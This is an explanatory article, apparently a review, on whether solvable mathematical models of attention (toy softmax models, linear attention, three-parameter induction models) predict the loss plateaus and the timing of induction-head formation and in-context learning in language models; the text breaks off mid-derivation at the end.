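# Whether solvable models of attention predict when in-context learning emerges in real language models

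## What are in-context learning, induction heads and solvable attention models?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. For example, if an invented surname has already appeared in the prompt, the model will usually give it a higher probability the next time its first syllable appears. In-weights learning instead stores an association in the weights during training, such as "Barack" being followed by "Obama". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that components called induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning. It linked their formation to a bump in the training loss during a short window early in pretraining, called the phase change. Theorists have also built solvable attention models, which are simple enough that their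 whole course of training can be worked out mathematically. In these models too, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The similarity between the two loss curves suggests that the mathematics may describe the phase change in real language models, but doesn't prove it.

### Next-token prediction and the units of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/20 gives a loss of about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 1/10 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a very large amount of text.

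It does so in updates. At each update the optimizer takes a batch of sequences, computes the gradient of the loss on them and moves the weights a small step. With $U$ updates, a batch size of $B$ sequences and a context size of $C$ tokens per sequence, the model has seen

$$N = U \times B \times C$$

tokens. The bookkeeping matters more than it looks. In one set of runs by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the context size is 1,024 and the batch size goes as high as 512. At a batch size of 16, a billion tokens takes about 61,000 updates; at 512 it takes about 1,900. So an event can come earlier in updates and later in tokens, and any claim about timing has to say which clock it uses. Researchers also can't watch training continuously after the fact. They work from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along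 the way, and nothing finer than the gap between two checkpoints is visible.

### What an attention head computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its results to those vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, the other main component, process each position separately, and the basic induction mechanism doesn't need them.

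An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Take a head and a position $i$ whose residual-stream vector is $x_i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, by taking dot products, and turns the results into attention weights with the softmax function:

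$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

Real implementations divide the dot products by a constant before exponentiating them. The weights are positive and sum to one. Because of the exponential, modest differences in score become large differences in attention. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

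Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable jobs, and an induction head has to do both correctly. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values and output matrix determine what it moves from there.

### The induction mechanism

In the sequence A B x y A, B followed the earlier A, so B is a reasonable guess for what comes next. Two attention heads in successive layers can produce that guess.

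| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | x | y | A |
| Written by the previous-token head | nothing useful | "A came before" | "B came before" | "x came before" | "y came before" |
| Match with the current token, A | no | yes | no | no | no |

The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into a spare part of the residual stream. After the first layer, position $s$ therefore holds both its own token and the previous one, which *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) writes as the pair $z_s = [x_{s-1}, x_s]$. Position 2 thus holds (A, B).

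The induction head sits in the second layer. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys encode the predecessor half of each pair, so only the key at position 2 matches, and the softmax puts most of the attention there. Position 1 also contains an A, but its key doesn't match because it encodes whatever came before that A. The value at position 2 encodes the other half of the pair, B, and the output matrix turns it into a higher score for B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as computing the key from tokens shifted back by one, which is why a query for A matches the key at B's position.

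The circuit works for any tokens A and B, so a model that has it can continue a repeated string of random tokens even if that string never occurred in its training data. A stored table of common word pairs can't do this.

The induction mechanism needs two layers because, in the first layer, the score between positions 5 and 2 can depend only on the tokens at those positions and on the positions themselves. The key at position 2 contains no information about the A before it, because no earlier head has copied that information there. A single attention layer can still learn fixed rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, but it would need a separate rule for every combination of tokens.

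Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their proof uses a sequence containing $k$ bits, each preceded by a marker. One marker is a question mark and the rest are zeros. The sequence ends in another question mark, so the correct final output is the bit that followed the first one. In a one-layer model, the bits affect the final output only through one weighted sum per head, and that sum is the same whichever marker is the question mark. The rounded numbers in these sums must therefore encode all $k$ bits at once, which is possible only if the number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of numerical precision, grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant dimension are enough, and the precision need grow only with the logarithm of the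 length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer construction to heads that match on several preceding tokens instead of one.

Induction normally requires two layers, but not always. Olsson and colleagues designed a "smeared key" architecture, in which each key is a trainable blend of the current position's key and the previous one's. This builds the one-step shift into the layer, so a single layer can express induction. They also saw signs in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, of a different two-step route, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. A theory of how the previous-token route forms would not necessarily cover this one.

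### Two ways to measure it

The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the mechanism, one head at a time. Feed the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, the token at position $i$ last appeared at $i-n$, so an induction head should attend to position $i-n+1$. Aoyama and colleagues write the score as the average attention a head pays to that target:

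$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\; i-n+1}$$

They use $n = 50$ where the context allows. A perfect head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far scores about 0.014. The tokens are random so that the ordinary statistics of language can't lead a head to the right place for some other reason. The score doesn't measure copying. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it both attends to the right token and raises that token's probability.

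The in-context learning score belongs to the whole model and uses ordinary text. Let $L_i$ be the average loss at the $i$-th token of the context. Then

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A model with a loss of 3.1 at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500 scores −0.3, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues reverse the subtraction in one passage, so the sign is worth checking in any plot. They concede that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context, and by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear.

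The score doesn't change if a model improves equally at both positions. It also counts every use of context, including picking up the topic or the style, and it isn't a test of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from several worked examples in the prompt. The score and few-shot ability could therefore in principle change at different times, or one could change without the other.

### Gradient flow and solvable models

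Plain gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ by $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let the steps become infinitely small and the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth path, gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Differential equations are much easier to analyse than long chains of discrete steps. Dividing the flow time by the learning rate gives the approximate number of training updates, so $t = 5$ at $\eta = 0.001$ corresponds to about 5,000 updates. Theorists usually make a second idealisation and use the population loss, the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, which removes the noise from small batches. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes both idealisations as limits of ordinary training, the first as the learning rate goes to zero and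 the second as the batch size goes to infinity.

The resulting equations are still too hard to solve for a realistic transformer, because its billions of weights all affect one another. A solvable model is simplified enough that researchers can derive its training path mathematically, either exactly or within proven bounds. Simon and colleagues compare such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physics students solve in full to learn what to look for in other systems.

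The standard example predates transformers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no nonlinear functions between layers. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a carefully aligned starting point, and under those assumptions the training equations split into independent pairs. Each pair has a first-layer weight $a$, a second-layer weight $b$ and a target strength $s$ that the product $ab$ has to reach:

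$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Here $\tau = 1/\eta$, so $t$ counts updates. The quantity $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant along the path, which reduces two unknowns to one. If the weights start equal, their product $u = ab$ obeys the logistic equation $\tau\, du/dt = 2u(s-u)$, which has a textbook solution.

In attention, the softmax gets in the way. Linear attention leaves it out, so that the attention weights are plain products of queries and keys. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained such a layer on in-context linear regression. Each prompt lists $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ with $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, then gives a new input $x_q$ and leaves its $y$ for the model to predict. The vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the weights can't store it and the model has to work from the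 examples. If the key and query matrices of each head merge into one, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_h v_h\, \beta^\top U_h\, x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} y_n x_n$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $v_h$ is a value weight and $U_h$ comes from the merged matrix. Each term multiplies one trainable weight by another, just as in $ab$, so the older solution carries over. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and vanishingly small initial weights, Zhang and colleagues obtain a formula for the model's output at every moment of training.

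This is a real attention layer learning an in-context task, but it contains no induction head. Each $x_n$ is already in the same column as its $y_n$, so the layer doesn't need a previous-token head, which joins neighbouring items in a language model.

Other solvable models involve different trade-offs. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) chooses initial weights for which linear attention only rescales features along fixed directions. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves bounds instead of an exact solution. Near a point where the gradient vanishes, it replaces the true flow with a linear approximation and proves that the approximation holds for a time that grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the initial weights. Simon and colleagues say that each nonlinear solvable model captures part of the dynamics and that no unified framework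 exists.

### Four things a theory could predict

"The theory predicts the phase change" can mean at least four different things, and a model may succeed at one and fail at another.

*Order* concerns which parts form first, such as whether the previous-token head appears before the induction head or the two grow together. Testing this requires a separate measure for each part and checkpoints close enough together to distinguish these cases. It doesn't require a calibrated time scale, because stretching or compressing the time axis doesn't change the order.

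*Shape* means how long the curve's plateau lasts compared with its drop, and whether there is one drop or several. In the logistic equation, $u/s$ plotted against $st/\tau$ depends only on the starting value of $u/s$, so the model predicts a shape even when $s$ and $\tau$ are unknown. Comparing this shape with a real run is harder, because the same run looks more or less abrupt depending on which quantity is on the vertical axis and whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

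*Scaling* is how the timing changes when one setting changes, such as the learning rate, the context size or the size of the initial weights. For example, doubling $\eta$ in the logistic equation halves the number of updates needed to reach each stage. A scaling prediction gives the ratio between timings but leaves a constant free, which can be estimated from one observed run. It also needs an agreed emergence point, the moment when a chosen measure starts to rise sharply. Aoyama and colleagues fit a series of straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and use the first bend as this point. A fixed threshold would give different numbers, though the ratios between runs might well stay the same.

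The *actual update* is the most demanding because it requires a number, stated before the run starts, for when the change will happen. Even the two-weight model needs $s$, the initial weights and the learning rate to produce that number, and it isn't obvious what value $s$ should have for a transformer trained on web text. A formula fitted to earlier runs could supply the number without a derivation. That would be useful to whoever is paying for the run, but its success would be evidence that training is regular, and only a derived constant would support the solvable model.

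## Why does loss stay flat and then drop suddenly in a solvable attention model?

In the solvable models, the loss stays flat at first because several groups of weights have to work together, and each group gets a training signal in proportion to how far the others have progressed. At the start none has progressed much, so they all change slowly. Progress in one group speeds up the others, so most of the fall in the loss happens in a short stretch at the end. The start is slow in some models because attention is spread thinly over a long sequence, and in others because the initial weights are small. These two causes lead to different predictions about timing.

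### A model with two moving quantities

The simplest case comes from Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Each training example is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries, and only the last vector matters. The correct output is $y^* = W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The model computes

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_t$ are the softmax of $T$ scores $a_t$. Training adjusts both the scores and the matrix $W$. There are no queries or keys, so attention depends only on position. Since $W^*$ is the same in every sequence, this isn't in-context learning either. What the task shares with an induction head is the need to pick out one token among many.

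Training starts with $W = 0$ and all scores equal. From there, under gradient flow on the population loss, the scores of the irrelevant tokens stay equal to one another and $W$ stays proportional to $W^*$. Two numbers therefore describe the whole model. One is $w$, the size of $W$ along $W^*$, which has to reach $\sqrt d$. The other is the attention gap $\Delta a$, the score of the last token minus the score of any other. The attention on the last token is then $\alpha = 1/(1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta a})$, and the remaining error is $E = \sqrt d - \alpha w$. The training equations are

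$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha E - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 w}{T-1}\right]$$

$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w}{d}\left[E + \frac{(1-\alpha)w}{T-1}\right]$$

The positive term in the equation for $w$ is the useful signal. It is proportional to the error $E$ and to $\alpha$, because the relevant vector reaches $W$ only with weight $\alpha$. The negative term comes from the irrelevant vectors, which also pass through $W$ and add noise to the output. A larger $W$ amplifies that noise, so this term pushes $w$ down.

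The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in the equation for $\Delta a$ is the slope of the softmax, which is close to zero when attention is near 0 or 1. The factor $w$ appears because where the model attends makes no difference if $W$ outputs nothing. Inside the bracket, the first term is the benefit of letting more of the relevant vector through, and the second is the benefit of letting less noise through.

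With $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, training starts at $\alpha = 1/512$ and $w = 0$, so at first the attention gap doesn't move and $w$ grows at a rate of only $1/(\sqrt d\, T) = 1/4096$. The matrix has to start aligning with its target before attention gets any signal. Once it does, attention shifts towards the relevant token. This strengthens the signal for $w$, which in turn strengthens the signal for attention.

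### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, $\alpha \approx (1 + \Delta a)/T$. Substituting this and dropping the terms that become negligible for large $T$ and $d$ leaves a linear system with a single rate, $r = 1/(\sqrt d\, T)$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = r(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = r w$$

Its solution is $w = \sinh(rt)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(rt) - 1$. For small $t$ these are about $rt$ and $(rt)^2/2$, so the weights do move first and attention follows. The loss starts at 1/2 and, to the same approximation, equals $\tfrac12[1 - r\sinh(2rt)]$. Let the plateau end when the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Then $\sinh(2rt) = \varepsilon/r$, and because $\sinh$ grows exponentially, the time is a logarithm divided by $2r$. Zucchet and colleagues state it as

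$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt d\, T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon \sqrt d\, T\right)$$

With $d = 64$, $T = 512$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, this gives about 16,600 time units, where one unit is one update at a learning rate of 1. With $T = 1024$, it gives about 36,000. Strictly, the logarithm should contain $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which raises the two figures to about 18,000 and 38,800.

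A linear approximation around the starting point is rough when $\varepsilon$ is as large as 0.8, because the model is by then far from that point. At 18,000 time units the linear solution gives $w \approx 40$, although $w$ converges to 8. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues measured the time for the loss to fall to a fifth of its initial value and fitted $1.51\, T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, which gives about 5,600 for the same example. The linear formula therefore has nearly the right dependence on $T$ and $d$, but it overestimates the time by a factor of about three.

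The equations allow a better estimate than the paper's. While attention is still small, $\alpha \approx e^{\Delta a}/T$. Keeping this exponential gives $dw/dt = r e^{\Delta a}$ and $d\Delta a/dt = r w e^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other gives $d\Delta a/dw = w$, hence $\Delta a = w^2/2$, and the time for $w$ to run away is

$$\frac1r \int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sqrt d\, T \approx 1.25\,\sqrt d\, T$$

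For the example, this expression gives about 5,100, which is within 10% of the fitted value. It also has no logarithm, which agrees with the fitted exponents. If the plateau grew as $T \ln T$, the fitted exponent for $T$ should have been about 1.1 instead of 0.99.

The same calculation shows how little the loss reveals along the way. These are approximate values for $d = 64$ and $T = 512$:

| Share of the plateau elapsed | $w$ (target 8) | Attention on the relevant token | Loss, relative to the start |
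|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.25% | 99.96% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.75% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 2.6 | 5% | 97% |

Nearly all of the drop happens in the last 1% of the plateau and just after it. Learning then slows again because the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ shrinks as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The remaining improvement comes from slowly widening the attention gap.

The two equations depend on idealised starting weights, so Zucchet and colleagues trained the toy model with random initial weights, a random target matrix, $T = d = 256$ and ordinary stochastic gradient descent with batches of 32. Over five random seeds, the equations closely matched the loss, the attention and $w$. This is good evidence that they describe the toy model, though a transformer has many more components.

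Repetition in the data gives another check on the mechanism. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the sequence, it starts with $B$ times as much attention, and the theory gives a plateau proportional to $\sqrt d\, T/B$. The fitted exponent for $B$ is −0.99. Repetition across sequences works less directly. Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of sequences the relevant vector is always the same one. $W$ then learns its effect on that vector quickly, attention rises earlier as a result, and the other directions benefit from the improved attention. The predicted plateau is proportional to

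$$\frac{\sqrt d\, T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

so with $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$ it is about four times shorter. It shortens even when the researchers measure the loss on sequences without the repeated vector. In the long run, though, repetition slows training down, because the model sees less of everything else.

### Saddle points

Linear attention plateaus for a different reason. A stationary point of the loss is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, and it is a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions from there but not in others. Gradient flow that starts exactly at a saddle point never leaves. If it starts nearby, it leaves slowly because the gradient there is small.

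In the two-weight model of Saxe and colleagues, $a = b = 0$ is a saddle because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Near zero, $da/dt = sb/\tau$ and $db/dt = sa/\tau$, so two equal weights grow as $e^{st/\tau}$. They take about $(\tau/s)\ln(1/\delta)$ to grow from a small size $\delta$ to a size of order one. During most of that time, their product is too small to affect the loss much.

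In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the weights start at exactly zero but still escape the plateau, because the starting point isn't quite stationary and $w$ begins to move at once. The plateau is long because each step of progress is scaled down by a factor of $1/T$.

### Merged keys and queries give one drop

Zhang and colleagues analysed two versions of linear attention, both trained on in-context linear regression. In one, a single matrix per head replaces the product of the key and query matrices, a common simplification in theoretical work. Each head then has two trainable factors, the value weight $v_h$ and the merged matrix $U_h$. The only stationary points are the point where all the weights are zero, which is unstable, and the weight settings with the lowest possible loss. A run that starts near zero meets no other stationary point on its way to the lowest loss, so the loss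 drops only once.

Adding heads doesn't change this. When the initial weights are small, a conservation law keeps all the heads' merged matrices almost parallel, so the heads learn the same thing at the same time and differ only in scale.

The length of the plateau is approximately

$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs $x_n$, the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $w_{\text{init}}$ is the overall size of a layer's initial weights. Inputs with more variance give a stronger signal and a shorter wait. When the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one in each of $D$ dimensions, the model's prediction during training is $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, where $\beta$ is the average of $y_n x_n$ over the prompt, $x_q$ is the new input, and

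$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt D\, t/\tau}}{\left(1 + \frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt D\, t/\tau} - 1\right) + \sqrt D / w_{\text{init}}^2}$$

with $N$ examples in the prompt. This is an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero until the exponential in the denominator catches up with the large constant $\sqrt D / w_{\text{init}}^2$, and then it rises quickly to its final value.

### Separate keys and queries give a staircase

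Transformers train keys and queries as separate matrices. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector $k_h$ and one query vector $q_h$, and three small factors multiply one another instead of two. Gradient flow can then stall at $2^D$ distinct functions rather than two, one for each subset of directions in the input data that the model might have learned. These directions are the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ is the variance of the inputs along the $m$-th direction.

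From small initial weights, training visits only $D + 1$ of these points, in a fixed order. It starts at zero, then the model learns the direction with the largest variance, then the next largest, and so on. Each time, the key and query of one head align with a new direction and grow, while the other heads hardly change. With long prompts, the $m$-th drop lowers the loss by about $\lambda_m$.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with $D = 4$, prompts of 31 examples and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In theory, the loss starts at 1 and drops in steps to about 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14. In the simulations, it plateaued close to these levels. If training stops on one of these plateaus, the model can already do regression in context, using only the directions it has learned so far. The model therefore learns to use the context gradually over the whole run, although each step is abrupt. *Exact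 Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* likewise traces staged learning to the covariance of the inputs.

While a head is learning its direction, its value weight $v$ follows a single equation, which near the saddle reduces to

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} \approx \lambda_m^2 v^2$$

Each factor grows in proportion to the product of the other two, which is where the square comes from. Solving this gives a plateau of about $\tau / (\lambda_m^2\, v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the size of the value weight when the plateau begins. From the same starting size, the direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as the one with variance 0.4. For a later plateau, $v_0$ depends on both the random initial weights and what happened during the earlier plateaus, so in the simulations the timing of later drops varies more across random seeds and is harder to predict.

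The number of visible steps also depends on the rank of the heads, which is the number of key-query pairs in each one. All the pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair learns slowly until that weight has grown, and the others then learn quickly. With $D = 8$, Zhang and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus at rank 1, four at rank 2 and two at rank 4. Heads in real transformers have many key-query pairs, so a real loss curve with one visible drop doesn't count against the staircase theory. The optimizer matters too. In the idealised version of the Muon optimizer that *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses, all the heads learn at the same time.

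### The role of initialisation scale

Models with merged and separate key and query matrices differ most in how the plateau's length depends on the size of the initial weights. With merged matrices, the length depends on the logarithm of that size. For $D = 4$ and variance one in each direction, initial sizes of 0.01 and 0.0001 give plateaus of about $2.3\tau$ and $4.6\tau$, so making the weights a hundred times smaller only doubles the plateau. With separate matrices, the length of the first plateau is inversely proportional to the initial size, so the same change makes it a hundred times longer.

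*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* finds the same inverse dependence in a linear-attention model. In this model, training on two related families of tasks shortens the plateau because the directions common to both families carry a stronger signal and grow first. However, it shortens the main growth phase by at most about 17 percent, an estimate that relies on an assumed relationship between the fast and slow directions. A modest change in initialisation scale therefore affects the model's plateau more than the best possible mix of tasks does.

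All of these formulas assume small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues varied the scale of those weights from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1 with merged matrices and from 0.02 to 0.8 with separate ones. The plateaus shortened as the scale rose, and at the largest values they disappeared and the loss fell smoothly from the first update. Practical initialisations often lie between these extremes. At intermediate scales, the simulated loss curves combined plateaus with smooth decline, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that loss curves look similar around the time induction heads form in real models. If so, real training runs only partly approach the small-weight limit that the formulas describe.

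The two kinds of plateau also respond differently to context length. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the plateau. In linear attention, the number of examples $N$ affects only the levels at which the loss settles and doesn't appear in the estimates of plateau length. This is because every example in the regression prompt is informative, so averaging over more of them doesn't weaken the signal, whereas the toy task has a single informative token, which uniform attention dilutes. The toy task is the better guide to how context length affects induction heads, because they also have to find particular tokens.

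### Does softmax attention behave the same way?

*Focus and Dilution* extends the saddle-point account to a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, trainable embeddings and the usual next-token loss. The model is trained on sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. When the weights are near zero, training changes the embeddings and the output matrix but, to first order, not the query and key matrices. The embeddings and output matrix therefore grow first, and the token embeddings line up along one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. This growth brings the model to a second stationary point, where it predicts the overall token frequencies whatever the input.

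This second point is also a saddle, where the embeddings are stable but the query and key matrices grow exponentially in one direction. So the order is the same as in the toy model, with attention changing only after the other weights have learned something it can use. The logarithmic dependence on the initial weight size also fits the pattern in linear attention, because only two small matrices multiply each other at a time, first the embeddings and output weights, then the queries and keys.

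Training then proceeds in repeated cycles. Attention first concentrates on the most frequent token. The embeddings then adjust and weaken that preference, and small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open up a new direction for training. In a run with four tokens of frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most common token rose for all four queries between steps 350 and 550, then fell for the three rarer ones. The same small architecture trained on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories) also attended first to frequent tokens such as "the" and later shifted away from them.

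This is reasonable evidence that saddle points and staged learning still occur with softmax attention. It is weaker evidence about in-context learning, because the chain's transition probabilities are the same in every sequence. The model can store them in its weights, and its attention only has to learn to focus on the current token.

For softmax attention on tasks that do require the context, the theory is less complete. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning (2024)* derives the emergence and convergence of attention weights on in-context linear regression, but only by restricting the weights to a form that reduces the problem to their spectra and by dropping higher-order terms. Zhang and colleagues instead added softmax to their experiments and trained again. The loss still dropped once in the merged version and several times in the separate rank-one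 version, with slow phases in between, but the formulas for the plateau lengths don't cover these runs. All of these models have a single attention layer, so training them doesn't involve coordinating a previous-token head with an induction head.

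## What do solvable models predict about when an induction head forms?

Solvable models that include both halves of the induction mechanism predict that its parts develop in a fixed order, starting with the output weights. They also predict that the plateau's length grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context, that repetition within the context shortens the plateau, and that memorised associations lengthen it. These predictions come from small synthetic tasks, but researchers can also test them on language models because each concerns an order or a ratio.

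Most of this work uses one task. A sequence lists $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The model has to output that item's label. An induction head solves the task, with the item as A and its label as B.

### An induction head in three numbers

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only network with a small classifier on top. There were 32 possible labels, and each context contained 8 of them. Accuracy on new pairs rose slowly and then jumped. In the slow phase, the network learned only to pick one of the labels in the context, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/32 to 1/8. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump.

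Reddy explained the jump with a model that has three parameters. In the letters that later papers use, $\alpha$ is the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous token, $\beta$ is the strength of the second layer's match between the query and the copied item, and $\gamma$ measures how well the output layer turns a retrieved label into the right answer. With $L$ possible labels, the loss is

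$$\ln\!\left[1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\gamma\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}} + (L-N)\,e^{-\gamma\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}}\right], \qquad y = \frac{\beta\, e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}$$

The middle term counts the wrong labels in the context, and the last term counts the labels that don't appear there. When all three parameters are zero, only $\gamma$ has a gradient. Its magnitude is $(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$, about 0.044 for Reddy's settings, and it comes entirely from the absent labels, which even uniform attention can rule out. Once $\gamma$ has grown, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ start to affect the loss, which then falls steeply.

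If every label appears in every context, $L = N$ and this initial gradient vanishes. Two of six such runs reached the induction solution, and the other four drifted slowly to a worse one. The easy partial solution therefore helped here, because learning it trained the output weights that the induction head needed.

### Stages on Markov chains

Partial solutions can also get in the way. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three states. Each sequence had its own random table of transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate the table from the context. The models went through three stages:

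1. They gave every token the same probability.
2. They predicted each token according to how often it had appeared in the context (unigram counts).
3. They predicted according to which tokens had followed the current one (bigram counts).

Suppose a two-state sequence contains equal numbers of 1s and 2s, and 2 followed seven of the eight earlier 1s. If the current token is 1, the second stage gives 2 a probability of about 0.5. The best bigram estimate, which starts from a uniform prior, is $(7+1)/(8+2) = 0.8$. To compute it, the second layer has to attend to every token that followed a 1, so Edelman and colleagues call the circuit a statistical induction head. One-layer transformers never made the final transition. When the next token depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer added a fourth stage, for triples.

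Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram stage helps by changing the training chains so that single-token counts carried no information. The transformers then learned faster and hardly paused at an intermediate stage, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the unigram solution delays the bigram one, probably because it pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, which the model later has to undo.

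The calculation behind this follows the first two gradient steps of a simplified linear model. After one step, the second layer already tends to match each token with itself, while the first layer still gives the most weight to the current position. The previous position dominates in the first layer only after the second step. The second layer therefore learns first, although Edelman and colleagues say that the evidence for this order is less clear in the full transformer. The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily give extra weight to all odd distances back (1, 3, 5 and so on), although only a distance of 1 is useful. The same pattern appeared in the transformer shortly before its last drop in loss.

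### Why training stays in 19 dimensions

Reddy chose the three parameters by hand, whereas Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived them from gradient descent in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their transformer has two attention layers and a linear output layer, with merged key and query matrices and no MLPs. Each attention layer writes its output into separate coordinates instead of adding it to the existing vector. If items and labels have $D$ entries, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 for $D = 16$.

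They proved that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the value of $D$, if all weights start at zero, training uses the population loss, and rotating the item and label vectors, or the position vectors, leaves the data distribution unchanged. The proof uses the fact that a rotation that doesn't change the data distribution can't change the expected gradient either. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation. The position vectors also allow the fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. Each block of weights therefore reduces to one or two numbers or stays at zero, which leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

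In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions became large: Reddy's $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. When they trained only these three and held the rest at zero, the loss curve was almost the same but dropped slightly earlier. The proof covers the 19 dimensions, but the reduction to three is an experimental finding.

### Where the square comes from

For the timing, they assumed that only the three parameters can change, that training follows gradient flow from zero, that all input vectors are orthogonal with length one, and that the query always asks about the last pair. They count a parameter as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. For large $N$, the order is always $\gamma$, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$, and the times satisfy

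$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time stays between two fixed multiples of $N^2$.

While attention is still close to uniform, their gradient formulas simplify to

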